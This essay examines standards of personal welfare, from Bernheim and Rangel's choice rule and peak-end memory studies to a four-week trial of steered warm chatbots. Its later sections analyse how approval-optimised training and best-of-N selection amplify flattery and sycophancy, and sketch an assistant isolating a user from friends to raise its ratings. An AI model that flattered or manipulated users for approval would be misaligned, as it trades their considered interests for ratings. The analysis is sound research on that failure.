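Bernheim and Rangel propose ranking option x above option y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, regardless of when they choose, how the menu is ordered or which option is the default. This leaves two options unranked when the person's choices between them conflict. Bernheim and Rangel prove that these rankings never run in a circle, and that no other rule ranks more options without overruling some choice the person made.

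The rule gives no ranking for the chat when the later cost is between 6 and about 8.6, which is the whole range in which present bias changes the decision.

Longer delays make the rule weaker still. For a person with present bias, Bernheim and Rangel show that one course of life ranks above another only if W for the first exceeds U for the second. U is the usual quasi-hyperbolic value, in which β applies only once, and

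W = u₀ + βδu₁ + (βδ)²u₂ + …

In W, β applies again for each further period, because the person might face the choice as a series of daily decisions and be biased in each one. If β is 0.95 per day and δ is 1, a benefit thirty days away keeps 95% of its value in U but only about 21% in W. The rule is therefore useful for assessing a few days' procrastination, but of little use for assessing decisions about saving for retirement.

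Bernheim and Rangel allow economists to refine their welfare criterion by excluding some choices. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes look left and step into traffic coming from the right. This isn't evidence that they wanted to be hit, because they misread their options. A more ambitious refinement excludes decisions that people make in stages and keeps those in which they commit to a whole course of action at once. The best course is then usually the one the person prefers at the outset. This restores most of the long-run view, but only if the economist has already decided that staged choices don't count.

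### What a better-informed self would want

Philosophers have more often defined a person's good by what they would choose or want on reflection. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls identified it with the plan they would choose with "deliberative rationality", after carefully considering all the relevant facts and what carrying out each plan would be like. Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that what is good for someone is what a fully informed version of them would want their actual self to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk without realising that he is dehydrated. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids.

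Railton uses an adviser because what a fully informed person wants for themselves may not suit someone who is ignorant. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, points out that someone who already knew everything might have no wish to read or learn, even if an ignorant person should. An informed adviser can want things for the ignorant person that the adviser doesn't need.

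This standard works well for Lonnie because his problem is a false belief. It is less decisive about present bias, because the person who stays up chatting may know exactly how tired they will be, and more information won't necessarily make them care. Rawls thought a rational person would care equally about all parts of their life, so deliberation would remove the bias. But that is an extra claim about rationality, and it doesn't follow from being well informed.

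### The rational agent nobody has observed

Many behavioural economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to recover the person's underlying preferences. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, for example, call a decision bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden object that these underlying preferences may not exist.

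They imagine a man called Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria, depending on which is at the front of the counter. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how cake would affect his enjoyment and health. But if those facts don't settle which matters more, he can take whichever snack is at the front without making an error in reasoning. Economists who assume SuperReasoner would always pick the same snack are supposing that Joe has a perfectly consistent agent inside him whose choices are distorted by his psychology, and psychological research gives them no grounds for supposing this.

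The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that he could judge Joe's case without assuming an inner agent, because if Joe is generally concerned about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, health matters more to him than sweets. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden answered in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) that regret also depends on the setting. Joe regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror, but in the cafeteria he would have regretted having to eat the fruit if he had brought too little money for cake. Asking him which setting brings out his true self doesn't help, because his answer may also depend on the setting in which he is asked.

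Defenders of the objection concede some of its limits. Infante and colleagues accept that a household makes a mistake when it picks the more expensive of two tariffs for identical electricity. They also say it may be reasonable to model a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit as having two conflicting systems. Thoma argues that it is implausible to assume that people have hidden preferences they are acting against, except when their self-control fails, and Sugden agrees with her in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*. A dieter who eats cake while thinking "I shouldn't" is aware of the conflicting judgement, so there is no need to assume an inner agent who holds it.

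Sugden also grants that counting only unconflicted choices requires no inner agent, but he and Bernheim still disagree about which choices to leave out. Sugden reports that Bernheim (2021), in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics*, says he discards choices only for errors of fact or logic. Sugden accepts discarding the choice of a woman who picks a box of pears because she misremembers it as containing bananas. He rejects discarding choices in an experiment where people valued the same investment differently depending on whether they saw its final payout or its interest rate. The researchers took the payout valuation as correct for anyone who misunderstood compound interest. Sugden thinks the two descriptions are like two languages, neither of which is the correct one.

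*The Econ within or the Econ above* offers the alternative of asking whether a person's attitudes fit together rather than how the person reasons. This avoids relying on an inner agent, but if last night's judgement conflicts with this morning's, the test shows only that the person must give one up, not which one.

### Values and present aims

Some of a person's wishes may have more authority because the person endorses them. Harry Frankfurt (1971) gives the example of an unwilling addict, who wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire. *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioral Welfare Economics*, by DesRoches, applies a similar idea to Joe. If Joe is committed to his health, he cares about it both in the cafeteria and in front of the mirror, believes he has good reason to, and would still believe so after thinking it over. Eating cake then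 conflicts with something real in Joe's psychology. DesRoches doesn't claim that every choice involves such a commitment, and treats acting on one as evidence that Joe is better off, not as what being better off consists in.

This answers the inner-agent objection well when the person has the commitment. But Joe, in Infante and colleagues' example, also values small pleasures and thinks people can be too faithful to their resolutions. And a person can be fully committed to a value that serves them badly.

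In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit defended the present-aim theory, according to which what someone has most reason to do depends on the aims they have when they act. Under the rival self-interest theory, people must care equally about every part of their own lives. Parfit thought this was an unstable compromise, because it lets people give special weight to their own lives over other people's but not to the present over other times. He argued that if reasons can depend on who is acting, they can also depend on when that person acts.

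This is a theory of what people have reason to do, which may differ from what is good for them. Even so, it implies that a choice that leaves someone worse off tomorrow isn't necessarily a mistake. It doesn't justify serving every craving, since a dieter at a party still has the aim of losing weight. Parfit also considered versions in which only informed and clear-headed aims count. The hardest case for him is a person who cares very little about tomorrow even after thinking clearly. That person's future self will bear the consequences, but the theory gives the future self's wishes no weight unless the present self cares about them.

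### Four people to test them on

The table applies each standard to a dieter offered cake at a party, a person who keeps wanting one more year of life, a worker who always planned to work and did, and someone whose choice will change their values.

| | Dieter | One more year | Worker | Changed chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run view | Refuse | Die at a hundred | Work | What they prefer beforehand |
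| Informed preference | Unclear if the facts don't settle it | May depend on which argument they hear first | Less work, if reflection bears out the regret | No single informed standpoint |
| Unconflicted choice | No ranking | No ranking | Work | No ranking if later choices count |
| Endorsed values | Refuse, if committed to the diet | Whichever wish they endorse | Work, if committed to it | Different before and after |
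| Present aims | Whatever matters most at the party | Another year | Work | The values they hold when choosing |

The forum post *Humans are not agents* describes a person who doesn't want to live past a hundred but who each year wants to reach the next one, and always will. If their considered interests are their long-run preferences, they should die at a hundred. Yet it seems odd to call the wish to see another birthday a lapse of self-control, and at ninety-nine they know more about being old than they did at forty, when they made the plan. The person hasn't decided which wish should take priority. They will meet one of two philosophers, accept that philosopher's advice and never change their mind again. Whoever arranges the meeting, human or AI, therefore chooses the firm answer that the person's reflection produces.

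Self-control research usually assumes that people regret giving in to temptation. In *Repenting Hyperopia*, Keinan and Kivetz asked 63 travellers and park visitors to recall a time they had chosen work over pleasure, or pleasure over work, either in the previous week or at least five years before. On a seven-point scale, average regret about choosing work was 2.0 for recent decisions and 3.4 for old ones, while for choosing pleasure it was 2.2 and 1.4. For the older decisions, people felt less guilt about choosing pleasure and a stronger sense of having missed out by choosing work.

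Small groups recalling different events can't show how one person's regret develops. Someone thinking back five years may remember the wedding they missed and forget the ordinary evenings when working was sensible. Even the higher figure for work is below the middle of the scale, and Keinan and Kivetz accept that people probably regret smoking or running up extreme debts. But the pattern appeared again among 69 students. Those thinking about the previous week's winter break mostly wished they had worked and saved more, while those thinking about the previous year's mostly wished they had enjoyed themselves more.

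What a person will later regret depends on how much later, so it isn't a single standard. Others can also influence a choice by prompting the person to think about regret. In another of the experiments, 122 students chose between a $30 drugstore voucher and a subscription to an entertainment guide as a lottery prize. Of those who simply chose, 40% picked the guide, compared with 34% of those who first considered what they would regret the next day and 68% of those who considered what they would regret in ten years. In Keinan and Kivetz's field experiments, reported in *Remedying Hyperopia*, thinking about long-term regret led shoppers to buy more pleasurable things and spend more, so a shop could prompt such thoughts to increase its sales.

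Some excessive discipline fits the long-run view quite well. Keinan and Kivetz cite earlier work in which people committed themselves to a luxury in advance, then backed out when the time came. In the model, these people have a β above 1, and setting it to 1 favours the luxury. A worker who planned to work, did so and regretted it twenty years later is harder to fit into this view. Their choices never conflicted, so work was better under Bernheim and Rangel's rule. The regret doesn't change that result, because the worker can't go back and express it as a different choice.

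Some choices change the person who makes them. L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people deciding whether to have a first child can't know what it will be like for them, and that having one may change what they care about. A childless person may rate staying childless at 8 and parenthood at 5, while the parent they could become would rate parenthood at 9. Each would be content with their own life, so approval afterwards would support either choice.

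Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes taking a weighted average of the values of a person's past, present and future selves. If the present self in this example gets weight w and the future self gets the rest, staying childless scores 8, because the values don't change. Parenthood scores 5w + 9(1 − w), which is higher only if w is below a quarter. Pettigrew's method makes the disagreement precise, but people can reasonably choose different weights and so may reach different decisions from the same facts.

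### What doesn't depend on the standard

Approval that rests on a false belief about what an option will do is misplaced under all five standards, as long as Bernheim and Rangel's rule excludes mistaken choices. A user who approves of an investment tip because they wrongly think it is safe is making a mistake even by their current aims. So is someone who wants their business to succeed and believes false praise of their plan. Someone who recognises flattery and enjoys it anyway may not be making a mistake. Pressing the heart icon to say goodbye does not count as judging the answer good under any of the five standards.

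Habits are nearly as clear. With a β of 0.7, a single late-night chat is worth +0.4 to the person that night, but each further night of chatting they look ahead to adds 0.7 × (6 − 8) = −1.4. Two nights in a row are therefore worth −1.0, and thirty −40.2. Even at midnight, the person would rather never chat than chat every night. They would most like to chat tonight and stop tomorrow, but tomorrow they will want the same again. The habit is therefore bad for them by the long-run view, by their own aims in the moment, and, if staged choices are left out, by Bernheim and Rangel's rule.

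Whether one enjoyable late night is a mistake depends on the standard. It is a mistake under the long-run view, and for someone with a real commitment to sleep. The rule of unconflicted choice doesn't rank staying up against going to bed, and the person may be right to stay up if judged by their present aims. Claims about what people will regret need to include when they will regret it. If a choice changes someone's values, their later approval can't show that they chose well.

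## Experienced, remembered and decision utility

The five standards compared above all start from what a person chooses, wants or values. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham started from how things feel, and used "utility" to mean the pleasure or pain something brings. Economists gradually came to use the word for the weight an outcome has in people's choices, assuming that sensible people who want to feel good will choose accordingly. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) gave the two meanings separate names so that researchers could test that assumption.

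Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choice. Experienced utility is how good or bad an episode feels moment by moment. Remembered utility is how good or bad the episode seems when the person looks back on it.

The three kinds of utility can differ completely. Kahneman and colleagues imagine a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he doesn't favor either toaster. They have the same decision utility for him, and anyone who studied only his choices would conclude that he doesn't mind the shocks.

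### Adding up the moments

Suppose a meter records how a person feels at each moment t, with zero for a neutral state, positive numbers for pleasure and negative ones for pain. The total experienced utility of an episode lasting from time 0 to time T is then the area under the curve:

Total = ∫₀ᵀ u(t) dt

If the person gives a rating every five minutes, this is roughly the sum of the ratings multiplied by five.

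Kahneman and colleagues derive the rule from three conditions. Adding a neutral stretch to an episode leaves its total unchanged. Improving how any moment feels never lowers the total. Replacing one part of an episode with a part that has a higher total raises the whole episode's total. Anyone who accepts all three must add up feelings over time, possibly after rescaling the meter's readings while preserving their order and keeping neutral at zero.

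The condition about replacing parts looks too strong, because the value of an afternoon seems to depend on the morning. For example, reading a book is more welcome after tennis than after hours at a desk. The reply is that reading *feels* different in the two cases, so the meter has already registered the morning's effect.

A minute of pain counts the same in this total whenever it occurs, which is equivalent to setting both β and δ to 1 in the formula for quasi-hyperbolic discounting. The late-night chat is worth +6 that night and −8 the next day, so it totals −2, as it did on the long-run view. But here the 6 and the 8 have to be feelings, while on the long-run view they can stand for anything the person cares about.

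### Cold water and colonoscopies

People don't seem to add up moments when they look back. In an experiment that *Back to Bentham?* describes, people watched short film clips, some pleasant and some horrible, and moved a knob to show how they felt throughout. Their overall verdicts afterwards followed a simple formula, now called the peak-end rule:

Remembered utility ≈ (most intense moment + final moment) / 2

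This average correlated at 0.77 with the verdicts on pleasant clips and at 0.69 with those on unpleasant ones. Some people saw a version of a clip lasting about 45 seconds and others saw one lasting two minutes, but length made almost no difference to their verdicts once the peak and the end were taken into account.

The rule implies that lengthening an unpleasant episode can improve how it is remembered. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, mention an earlier experiment in which people judged a stranger's ordeal from discomfort ratings made every five minutes on a scale from 0 to 10. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although it only adds five more minutes of discomfort. The table applies the rule to both series and to another with a less mild ending.

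| Discomfort ratings | Peak-end score | Average | Total (rating × minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 8 | (8 + 8) / 2 = 8 | 5 | 75 |
| 2, 5, 8, 4 | (8 + 4) / 2 = 6 | 4.75 | 95 |
| 2, 5, 8, 6 | (8 + 6) / 2 = 7 | 5.25 | 105 |

Five more minutes at 4 lower the remembered discomfort from 8 to 6 and raise the total from 75 to 95.

Kahneman and colleagues then tested whether people would choose the larger total of pain for themselves. In the short trial, 32 male students held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds, which is moderately painful. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while the experimenter secretly warmed it to about 15 °C, which still hurts, but less for most people. Half had the long trial first. Seven minutes after the second trial, they learned that they would have to repeat one of the two and could pick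 which.

Of the 32 people, 22 chose the long trial, although the short one would have meant less pain. Seventeen of the 21 whose discomfort had clearly dropped during the extra half-minute chose the long trial, compared with five of the other 11. In a repeat of the experiment without the continuous ratings, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

Most of them remembered which trial was longer but didn't use the information. In unpublished experiments that Kahneman and colleagues mention, people who saw descriptions of a short and a long trial side by side almost always chose the short one. Presumably the comparison makes it obvious that the long trial is the short one plus extra pain.

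Hospital patients show the same pattern. In a 1996 Toronto study, people having a colonoscopy rated their discomfort every minute. Their later rating of the whole procedure had a correlation of 0.67 with the average of their worst and final ratings, but only 0.03 with the procedure's length, even though the procedures lasted from four minutes to more than an hour.

Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, reported a randomised trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. Patients did not know which group they were in. Those who had the longer procedure felt less pain in the final minutes (1.7 against 2.5 out of 10) and later rated their total discomfort lower (4.4 against 4.9). They were also less likely to rank the colonoscopy as the worst in a list of unpleasant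 experiences (8% against 14%).

The colonoscopy trial is weaker evidence than the cold-water experiment that people prefer more pain. The average pain and the length of the procedure didn't differ significantly between the groups, so the extended group may not have suffered more in total. The effect on behaviour was also small. Over about five years, 53% of the extended group came back for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the others, which could be due to chance. The difference became statistically significant only after Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for the patients' history, the reason for the examination and what the doctors found.

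The results also leave some doubt about the peak-end formula. Average pain correlated at 0.56 with patients' later ratings, compared with 0.44 for the worst moment and 0.33 for the final minutes. Someone who remembers an episode by its average will also think better of it after a mild extra stretch, as the table's second row shows. An ending at 6, as in the third row, would distinguish the two rules because it improves the peak-end score but worsens the average. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, a study of a demanding mental task, the average, the peak and the end each helped to predict people's later ratings, but the total did not. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined the available studies and found a large peak-end effect, stronger than the effect of duration. Duration counts for very little in any version of the formula.

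### What a rating at the end of a chat measures

A user who rates a conversation as it ends is looking back on it, so the rating is closest to remembered utility. If the peak-end pattern carries over, the rating depends mostly on the most striking exchange and the last one, and hardly at all on the conversation's length. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments in *Back to Bentham?* used short episodes in which people were passive, and none of the episodes mixed pleasant and unpleasant moments, as a long conversation easily might.

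A heart on a single message comes so soon that the user has little to misremember, so it may be closer to what the user felt in the moment, unless the user is judging the answer's accuracy or just being polite. When a labeller picks the better of two replies, the choice reveals the labeller's decision utility, although someone else will live with the results. Whether a user comes back the next day is evidence of the user's own decision utility.

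A rating given that night also leaves out the next day's cost, and present bias is only one possible reason. Someone asked at one in the morning how the chat was can truthfully answer "6", because the question was about the chat. Even a person with no present bias (β = 1) may ignore the next day's cost when rating the chat, whereas a present-biased person deciding whether to stay up would still count it, though at a discount. Asking "are you glad you stayed up?" would at least include that cost, and only then would the size of β affect the answer.

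### Wanting and liking

Psychologists also distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it out or keep it going. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, explain that the two usually go together but that people sometimes keep wanting something they like less and less. The severe cases are addictions to drugs or gambling. In milder and more common cases, such as heavy phone use, the activity takes time away from sleep or other people.

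Liking is close to experienced utility. Wanting influences decision utility but isn't the same thing, because a person can feel a strong pull towards something and refuse it. Wanting something without liking it is also a different problem from present bias. In the model of present bias, the person enjoys the late chat as much as they expected but gives too little weight to tomorrow. If the person still wants the chat but no longer enjoys it much, reminding them about tomorrow may not address that.

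### Four weeks with a friendlier model

Kirk and colleagues, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether this separation happens with chatbots. They ran two randomised trials with a total of 3,534 British adults, using Meta's openly available language model Llama-3.1-70B.

The researchers needed versions of the model that differed in how much they sought a relationship with the user. A relationship-seeking model jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had experiences, confides in the user and shows a personal interest in them. The researchers could have asked for this behavior in the model's instructions, but users can persuade a model to abandon its instructions. In simulated tests, a request to change style moved instructed models by about four points on a ten-point scale.

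Instead they used a steering vector. As a language model processes text, each of its layers passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. The steering vector is a fixed list of numbers, trained so that adding it to the activations at one layer makes replies more relationship-seeking, and subtracting it makes them colder and more formal. The team controlled the strength of the effect by multiplying the vector by λ, which took five values from −1 to +1, where 0 left the model unchanged. When the model was strongly steered, asking it to change its style had little effect.

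In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Chance decided three things for each person:

- which of the five values of λ their model had;
- whether they discussed emotional and personal matters or debated UK policy;
- whether the model remembered their earlier conversations.

In the other trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later. This trial randomized the same three things, but people were not randomly assigned between the two trials, so comparisons between one session and a month of sessions are weaker evidence than comparisons between warm and cold models.

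Participants reported nearly all the outcomes themselves, mostly on sliders from 0 to 100. The table gives the average difference in the four-week trial between those with a relationship-seeking model (λ above 0) and those with a relationship-avoiding one (λ below 0).

| What people reported | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 points |
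| How likeable it was | +5.4 points |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (could be chance) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 points |
| Feeling understood by the model | +10.3 points |
| Relying on it | +2.7 points |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 points |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations (could be chance) |
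| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (could be chance) |

The gap in engagingness shrank over the month, from about 11 points after the first conversation to about 4 after the twentieth. Roughly half of the change came from people finding the warm models less engaging, by 0.17 points per session, and the rest from people finding the cold ones more engaging, by 0.19 points per session.

Meanwhile, attachment grew. Sadness at the end of the week's conversations rose by about 1.9 points a week across the whole trial, and somewhat faster with the warmer models. Most of the rise came in the last week, when the conversations were ending for good, so people may have been answering a slightly different question by then. People felt less understood as the month went on, and this decline was also faster with the warmer models.

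Kirk and colleagues also looked at individuals, measuring wanting by sadness and liking by likeability and engagingness. For 23% of people, wanting rose while liking fell. The team estimates that one extra person shows this pattern for every 23 who get a warm model instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the warm model also discusses emotional matters. They classified people only by the direction of each trend, so the group includes some whose feelings hardly changed. The team's phrase "signals of dependency" is about as strong a description as the data support.

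The main check on self-report was a choice at the end. People heard that the servers would shut down, and could either say goodbye to their AI or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay. Forty-four per cent said goodbye, and the odds of doing so were about twice those after a single session. But the warm models as a group didn't get significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones, partly because the coldest model got surprisingly many. The behavioural evidence that warmth creates attachment is therefore weaker than the survey evidence.

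Warm models did improve people's mood immediately after a conversation, by 2.5 points more than cold ones, but this benefit also faded over the month. Four weeks with a warm model had no discernible effect on standard questionnaire measures of depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection or general wellbeing. The estimate for emotional health is fairly precise, with an interval from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations. But the daily conversations totalled only 100 to 200 minutes over the month, which is little time in which to expect anyone's mental health to change. The trial doesn't show what happens to people who talk to a companion for hours a day, or to people who were already struggling.

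People assigned to emotional conversations ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people assigned to policy debates, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with the single-session group, emotional health had improved in the policy group and was unchanged in the emotional group. Kirk and colleagues think the emotional conversations may have taken up time that people would have spent on something more beneficial, though this relies on the comparison with the single-session group, which wasn't randomized.

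### What first contact gets wrong

A developer who compared the warm and cold models on ratings of a single session, the usual kind in training, would see the warm models' advantage in engagingness as nearly three times as large as it is after a month. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences overstate people's long-term approval of relationship-seeking behaviour. They did not train any models on these ratings, so the effect of such training is an inference.

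However, participants still preferred the warm models after twenty sessions. Someone who waited a month before collecting ratings would misjudge the size of the preference less but would still pick the warm model. The twentieth rating also measures near-term approval, because participants gave it straight after a conversation, though with more practice. Nobody in the trial rated a conversation after seeing what came of it.

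The results depended more on which question people were asked than on when they were asked it. People never rated the warm models as significantly more helpful, and this comparison stayed stable all month. A developer who asked only about helpfulness on the first day would have had no reason to choose a warm model.

Engagingness and attachment were both highest with moderately warm models, at a λ of about 0.5, and people liked the warmest version less. The team scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same scale and placed the typical 2025 model at about 0.28. Training on first impressions could have pushed models towards the peak at 0.5, but developers may also have chosen a friendly tone deliberately.

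The steering changed sycophancy as well as warmth. In tests before the trials, the model's sycophancy score rose steadily with λ, from 37% at −1.5 to 89% at +1.5. Participants may therefore have liked the warm models at first partly because the models agreed with them, and the trials can't separate this effect from that of warmth.

### Happiness and other aims

In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) found that people mostly choose what they expect to make them happier. When they choose otherwise, they often seem to want something besides happiness. Both findings are reasons to hesitate before concluding from the evidence above that an assistant should ignore what people choose and maximise how they feel.

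One study surveyed 2,699 people: patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell University. In one scenario, a job pays $80,000 and leaves time for seven and a half hours of sleep, while another pays $140,000 and leaves time for six. Most respondents said which job would make them happier and also which they would choose. Across the scenarios, the two answers matched 83% of the time.

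Most mismatches between choice and expected happiness went in the same direction. In Denver, 12% of people expected to be happier with more sleep but would take the money, while only 1% did the opposite. Careless answers would have produced more equal numbers. When students chose between following their interests and a more practical career, 35% would take the practical career despite expecting to be happier with the other, and the reverse was true of 3%. As a check, the researchers also offered a choice between an apple and an orange, where little besides enjoyment is at stake, and only 5% of choices conflicted with expected happiness.

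Expected happiness predicted what people would choose far better than any other single factor. But a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status also helped to explain their choices, even when they expected the options to make them equally happy. For example, a student may choose a practical career partly for their parents' sake.

The choices were hypothetical, and Benjamin and colleagues suspect that some people gave matching answers to save effort, so 83% may be too high. More importantly, they measured how happy people *expected* to be. If someone is wrong about what they will enjoy, their choice and their prediction can agree and both be mistaken. *Back to Bentham?* cites experiments in which people could not predict how their taste for ice cream, yogurt or music would change over a week of eating or hearing it daily. People trying a friendly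 chatbot for the first time may be no better at predicting how much they will enjoy the twentieth conversation.

The study also doesn't establish that the other aims are good reasons. Some psychologists think people give too much weight to things they can count, such as salary, and too little to how an option will feel. If they are right, some of those who gave up sleep for money were making a mistake. Others were not, and an assistant that looked only at predicted happiness couldn't tell the two groups apart. Even Kahneman and colleagues recommend experienced utility only for cases where someone has already decided, on other grounds, that feeling is what matters, as it plausibly is in choosing between two ways to have a colonoscopy.

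The total discomfort of a single episode can mislead, because it omits how the memory affects later choices. In the cold-water experiment, people gained nothing from the extra half-minute, and Kahneman and colleagues call the preference for it a mistake. But a patient who remembers a colonoscopy as less unpleasant might return for the next one, which could find a cancer early. That would be worth an extra minute of mild discomfort.

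A chatbot rewarded for the total of a user's good feeling during conversations would gain by keeping the user talking for as long as it stayed even slightly enjoyable, because every pleasant minute adds to the total. End-of-chat ratings, which follow the peak-end pattern, largely ignore how long a conversation lasts. To correct the total, the developer would have to count the user's whole day, including the sleep they lost and the friend they didn't ring. Even with that record, the developer would still need to know whether this user, like the students who chose the practical career, was giving up some happiness on purpose.

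## How optimising for approval can exploit a bias

People often say that chatbots and social media exploit human biases. The word "exploit" covers at least three processes, which do different amounts of harm.

A system can copy a bias. An assistant that imitates a user who stays up late one night in three will suggest staying up late about one night in three. The user gains nothing, but departs no further from their plans than they would have alone.

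A system can also select for a bias when it generates many possible outputs, predicts how the person would rate each one and keeps the one with the highest predicted rating. If the person overrates some outputs more than others, the system will often keep one they overrate a great deal.

A system can also strengthen a person's bias. An assistant might talk a user out of seeing the friends who remind them of their plans, and then receive higher ratings because the user has less reason to end the chat.

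Sorting outputs by predicted rating is enough to select for ones that exploit a bias, without any intent or concept of bias. This happens even where the agent's model of human approval is exactly right, because the person really would rate the harmful output highly. It therefore differs from the problem Ryan Carey worried about, where the model is wrong, and a more accurate reward model does not prevent it.

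### What a rating leaves out

Suppose an output is worth u₀ to a person now and u₁ later, and the person foresees both. On the long-run view, which sets β to 1, its considered value is the plain sum. A present-biased person who rates it now gives less weight to what comes later:

Considered value = u₀ + u₁

Rating = u₀ + βu₁

Rating − considered value = −(1 − β)u₁

If the later effect is harmful, the rating overstates the output's value by (1 − β) times that harm. With a β of 0.7, the rating leaves out 30% of the delayed harm. It also understates delayed benefits by the same proportion.

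A student might ask an assistant for help before an exam. Tutoring is slightly unpleasant but leads to a better result than flattery about how well prepared they are, which feels good at the time. The student knows what each option will lead to.

| | Now | Later | Considered value | Rating (β = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring | −1 | +4 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Flattery | +5 | −5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Stronger flattery | +8 | −8 | 0 | 2.4 |

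If the assistant can offer only tutoring or the milder flattery, tutoring gets the highest rating and is also the better choice. Once the assistant can produce the stronger flattery, that gets the highest rating, even though it has no net value. The student is as biased as before, and only the range of outputs has grown. Flattery that brings a pleasure of k now and an equal harm later has a rating of 0.3k, so it is rated above tutoring whenever k is above 6.

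Picking the higher-rated of two outputs can reduce the considered value the person gets by at most (1 − β) times the difference between the outputs' delayed costs, because the rating equals the considered value plus (1 − β) times the delayed cost. (A delayed benefit counts as a negative cost.) For tutoring and the stronger flattery, the limit is 0.3 × 12 = 3.6, and the actual loss is 3.

The result depends heavily on β. If β is 0.75, which is the pooled estimate for non-monetary rewards, tutoring and the stronger flattery both get a rating of 2. If β is 0.9, flattery would need a strength of 26 to win. However, a rating that covers only the conversation equals u₀, as if β were 0, so even the milder flattery beats tutoring by 5 to −1.

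### What happens as training gets stronger

Training doesn't usually jump straight to the highest-rated output. It makes highly rated outputs more common, by an amount that depends on how hard the developer pushes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the standard idealised version, in which training ends with

new probability of an output ∝ old probability × e^(s × reward)

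where s is the strength of the optimisation. The table applies this to a model that starts out tutoring 90% of the time, flattering mildly 9% of the time and flattering strongly 1% of the time, with the student's ratings as the reward.

| Strength s | Tutoring | Flattery | Stronger flattery | Average rating | Average considered value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 1.78 | 2.70 |
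| 1 | 91% | 7% | 2% | 1.79 | 2.74 |
| 5 | 80% | 2% | 18% | 1.90 | 2.41 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.1% | 82% | 2.29 | 0.55 |

The average rating rises with each row of the table, while the considered value rises slightly and then falls sharply. A developer who tested the model at a strength of 1 would find that training had reduced flattery overall, and might reasonably decide to train harder.

Shapira and colleagues prove that gentle training makes a trait more common if outputs with the trait have a higher average reward than outputs without it. Under strong training, a few rare outputs with very high rewards can reverse this effect, as the strong flattery does here. They find a similar pattern for best-of-N selection, in which the system draws N outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward. The system keeps strong flattery whenever it draws it, which would happen in 4% of cases with four draws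 and 63% with a hundred.

They also tested the mechanism on real reward models, using questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the reward models scored agreement higher on average. On those questions, best-of-N selection produced more agreement as N rose, and on the others it produced less. This experiment tested a preference for agreement rather than present bias, but selection works the same way on both.

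The remedies differ. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty a developer can subtract from the reward to stop training from making agreement more common. Applying this penalty requires a reliable way to detect when a response endorses a false belief. The equivalent correction for present bias would subtract (1 − β) times the delayed cost, but that cost can't be inferred from a near-term rating, since tutoring and flattery of strength 6 could both produce a rating of 1.8.

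### How a well-meaning platform can make its users worse off

Many companies look at how long people stay as well as what they say they like. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, modelled a platform whose designers want to make users happy but can observe only how long they visit. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

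In the model, each user has an impulsive system that reacts only to the item in front of them and a reflective system that considers the whole visit. A visit proceeds as follows:

1. The reflective system decides whether to visit at all, based on a correct estimate of what a visit will be worth.
2. While the reflective system is interested, each item is worth v on average. Each item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing.
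3. After each item, there is a probability q that the reflective system still wants more. Otherwise it is done, and further items are worth nothing to it.
4. After each item, there is also a probability p that the impulsive system takes over and the user consumes the next item automatically. The reflective system can end the visit only when this doesn't happen.

The user therefore wants 1/(1 − q) items on average and then consumes another p/(1 − p) before managing to leave. Adding up the two phases gives

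Session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

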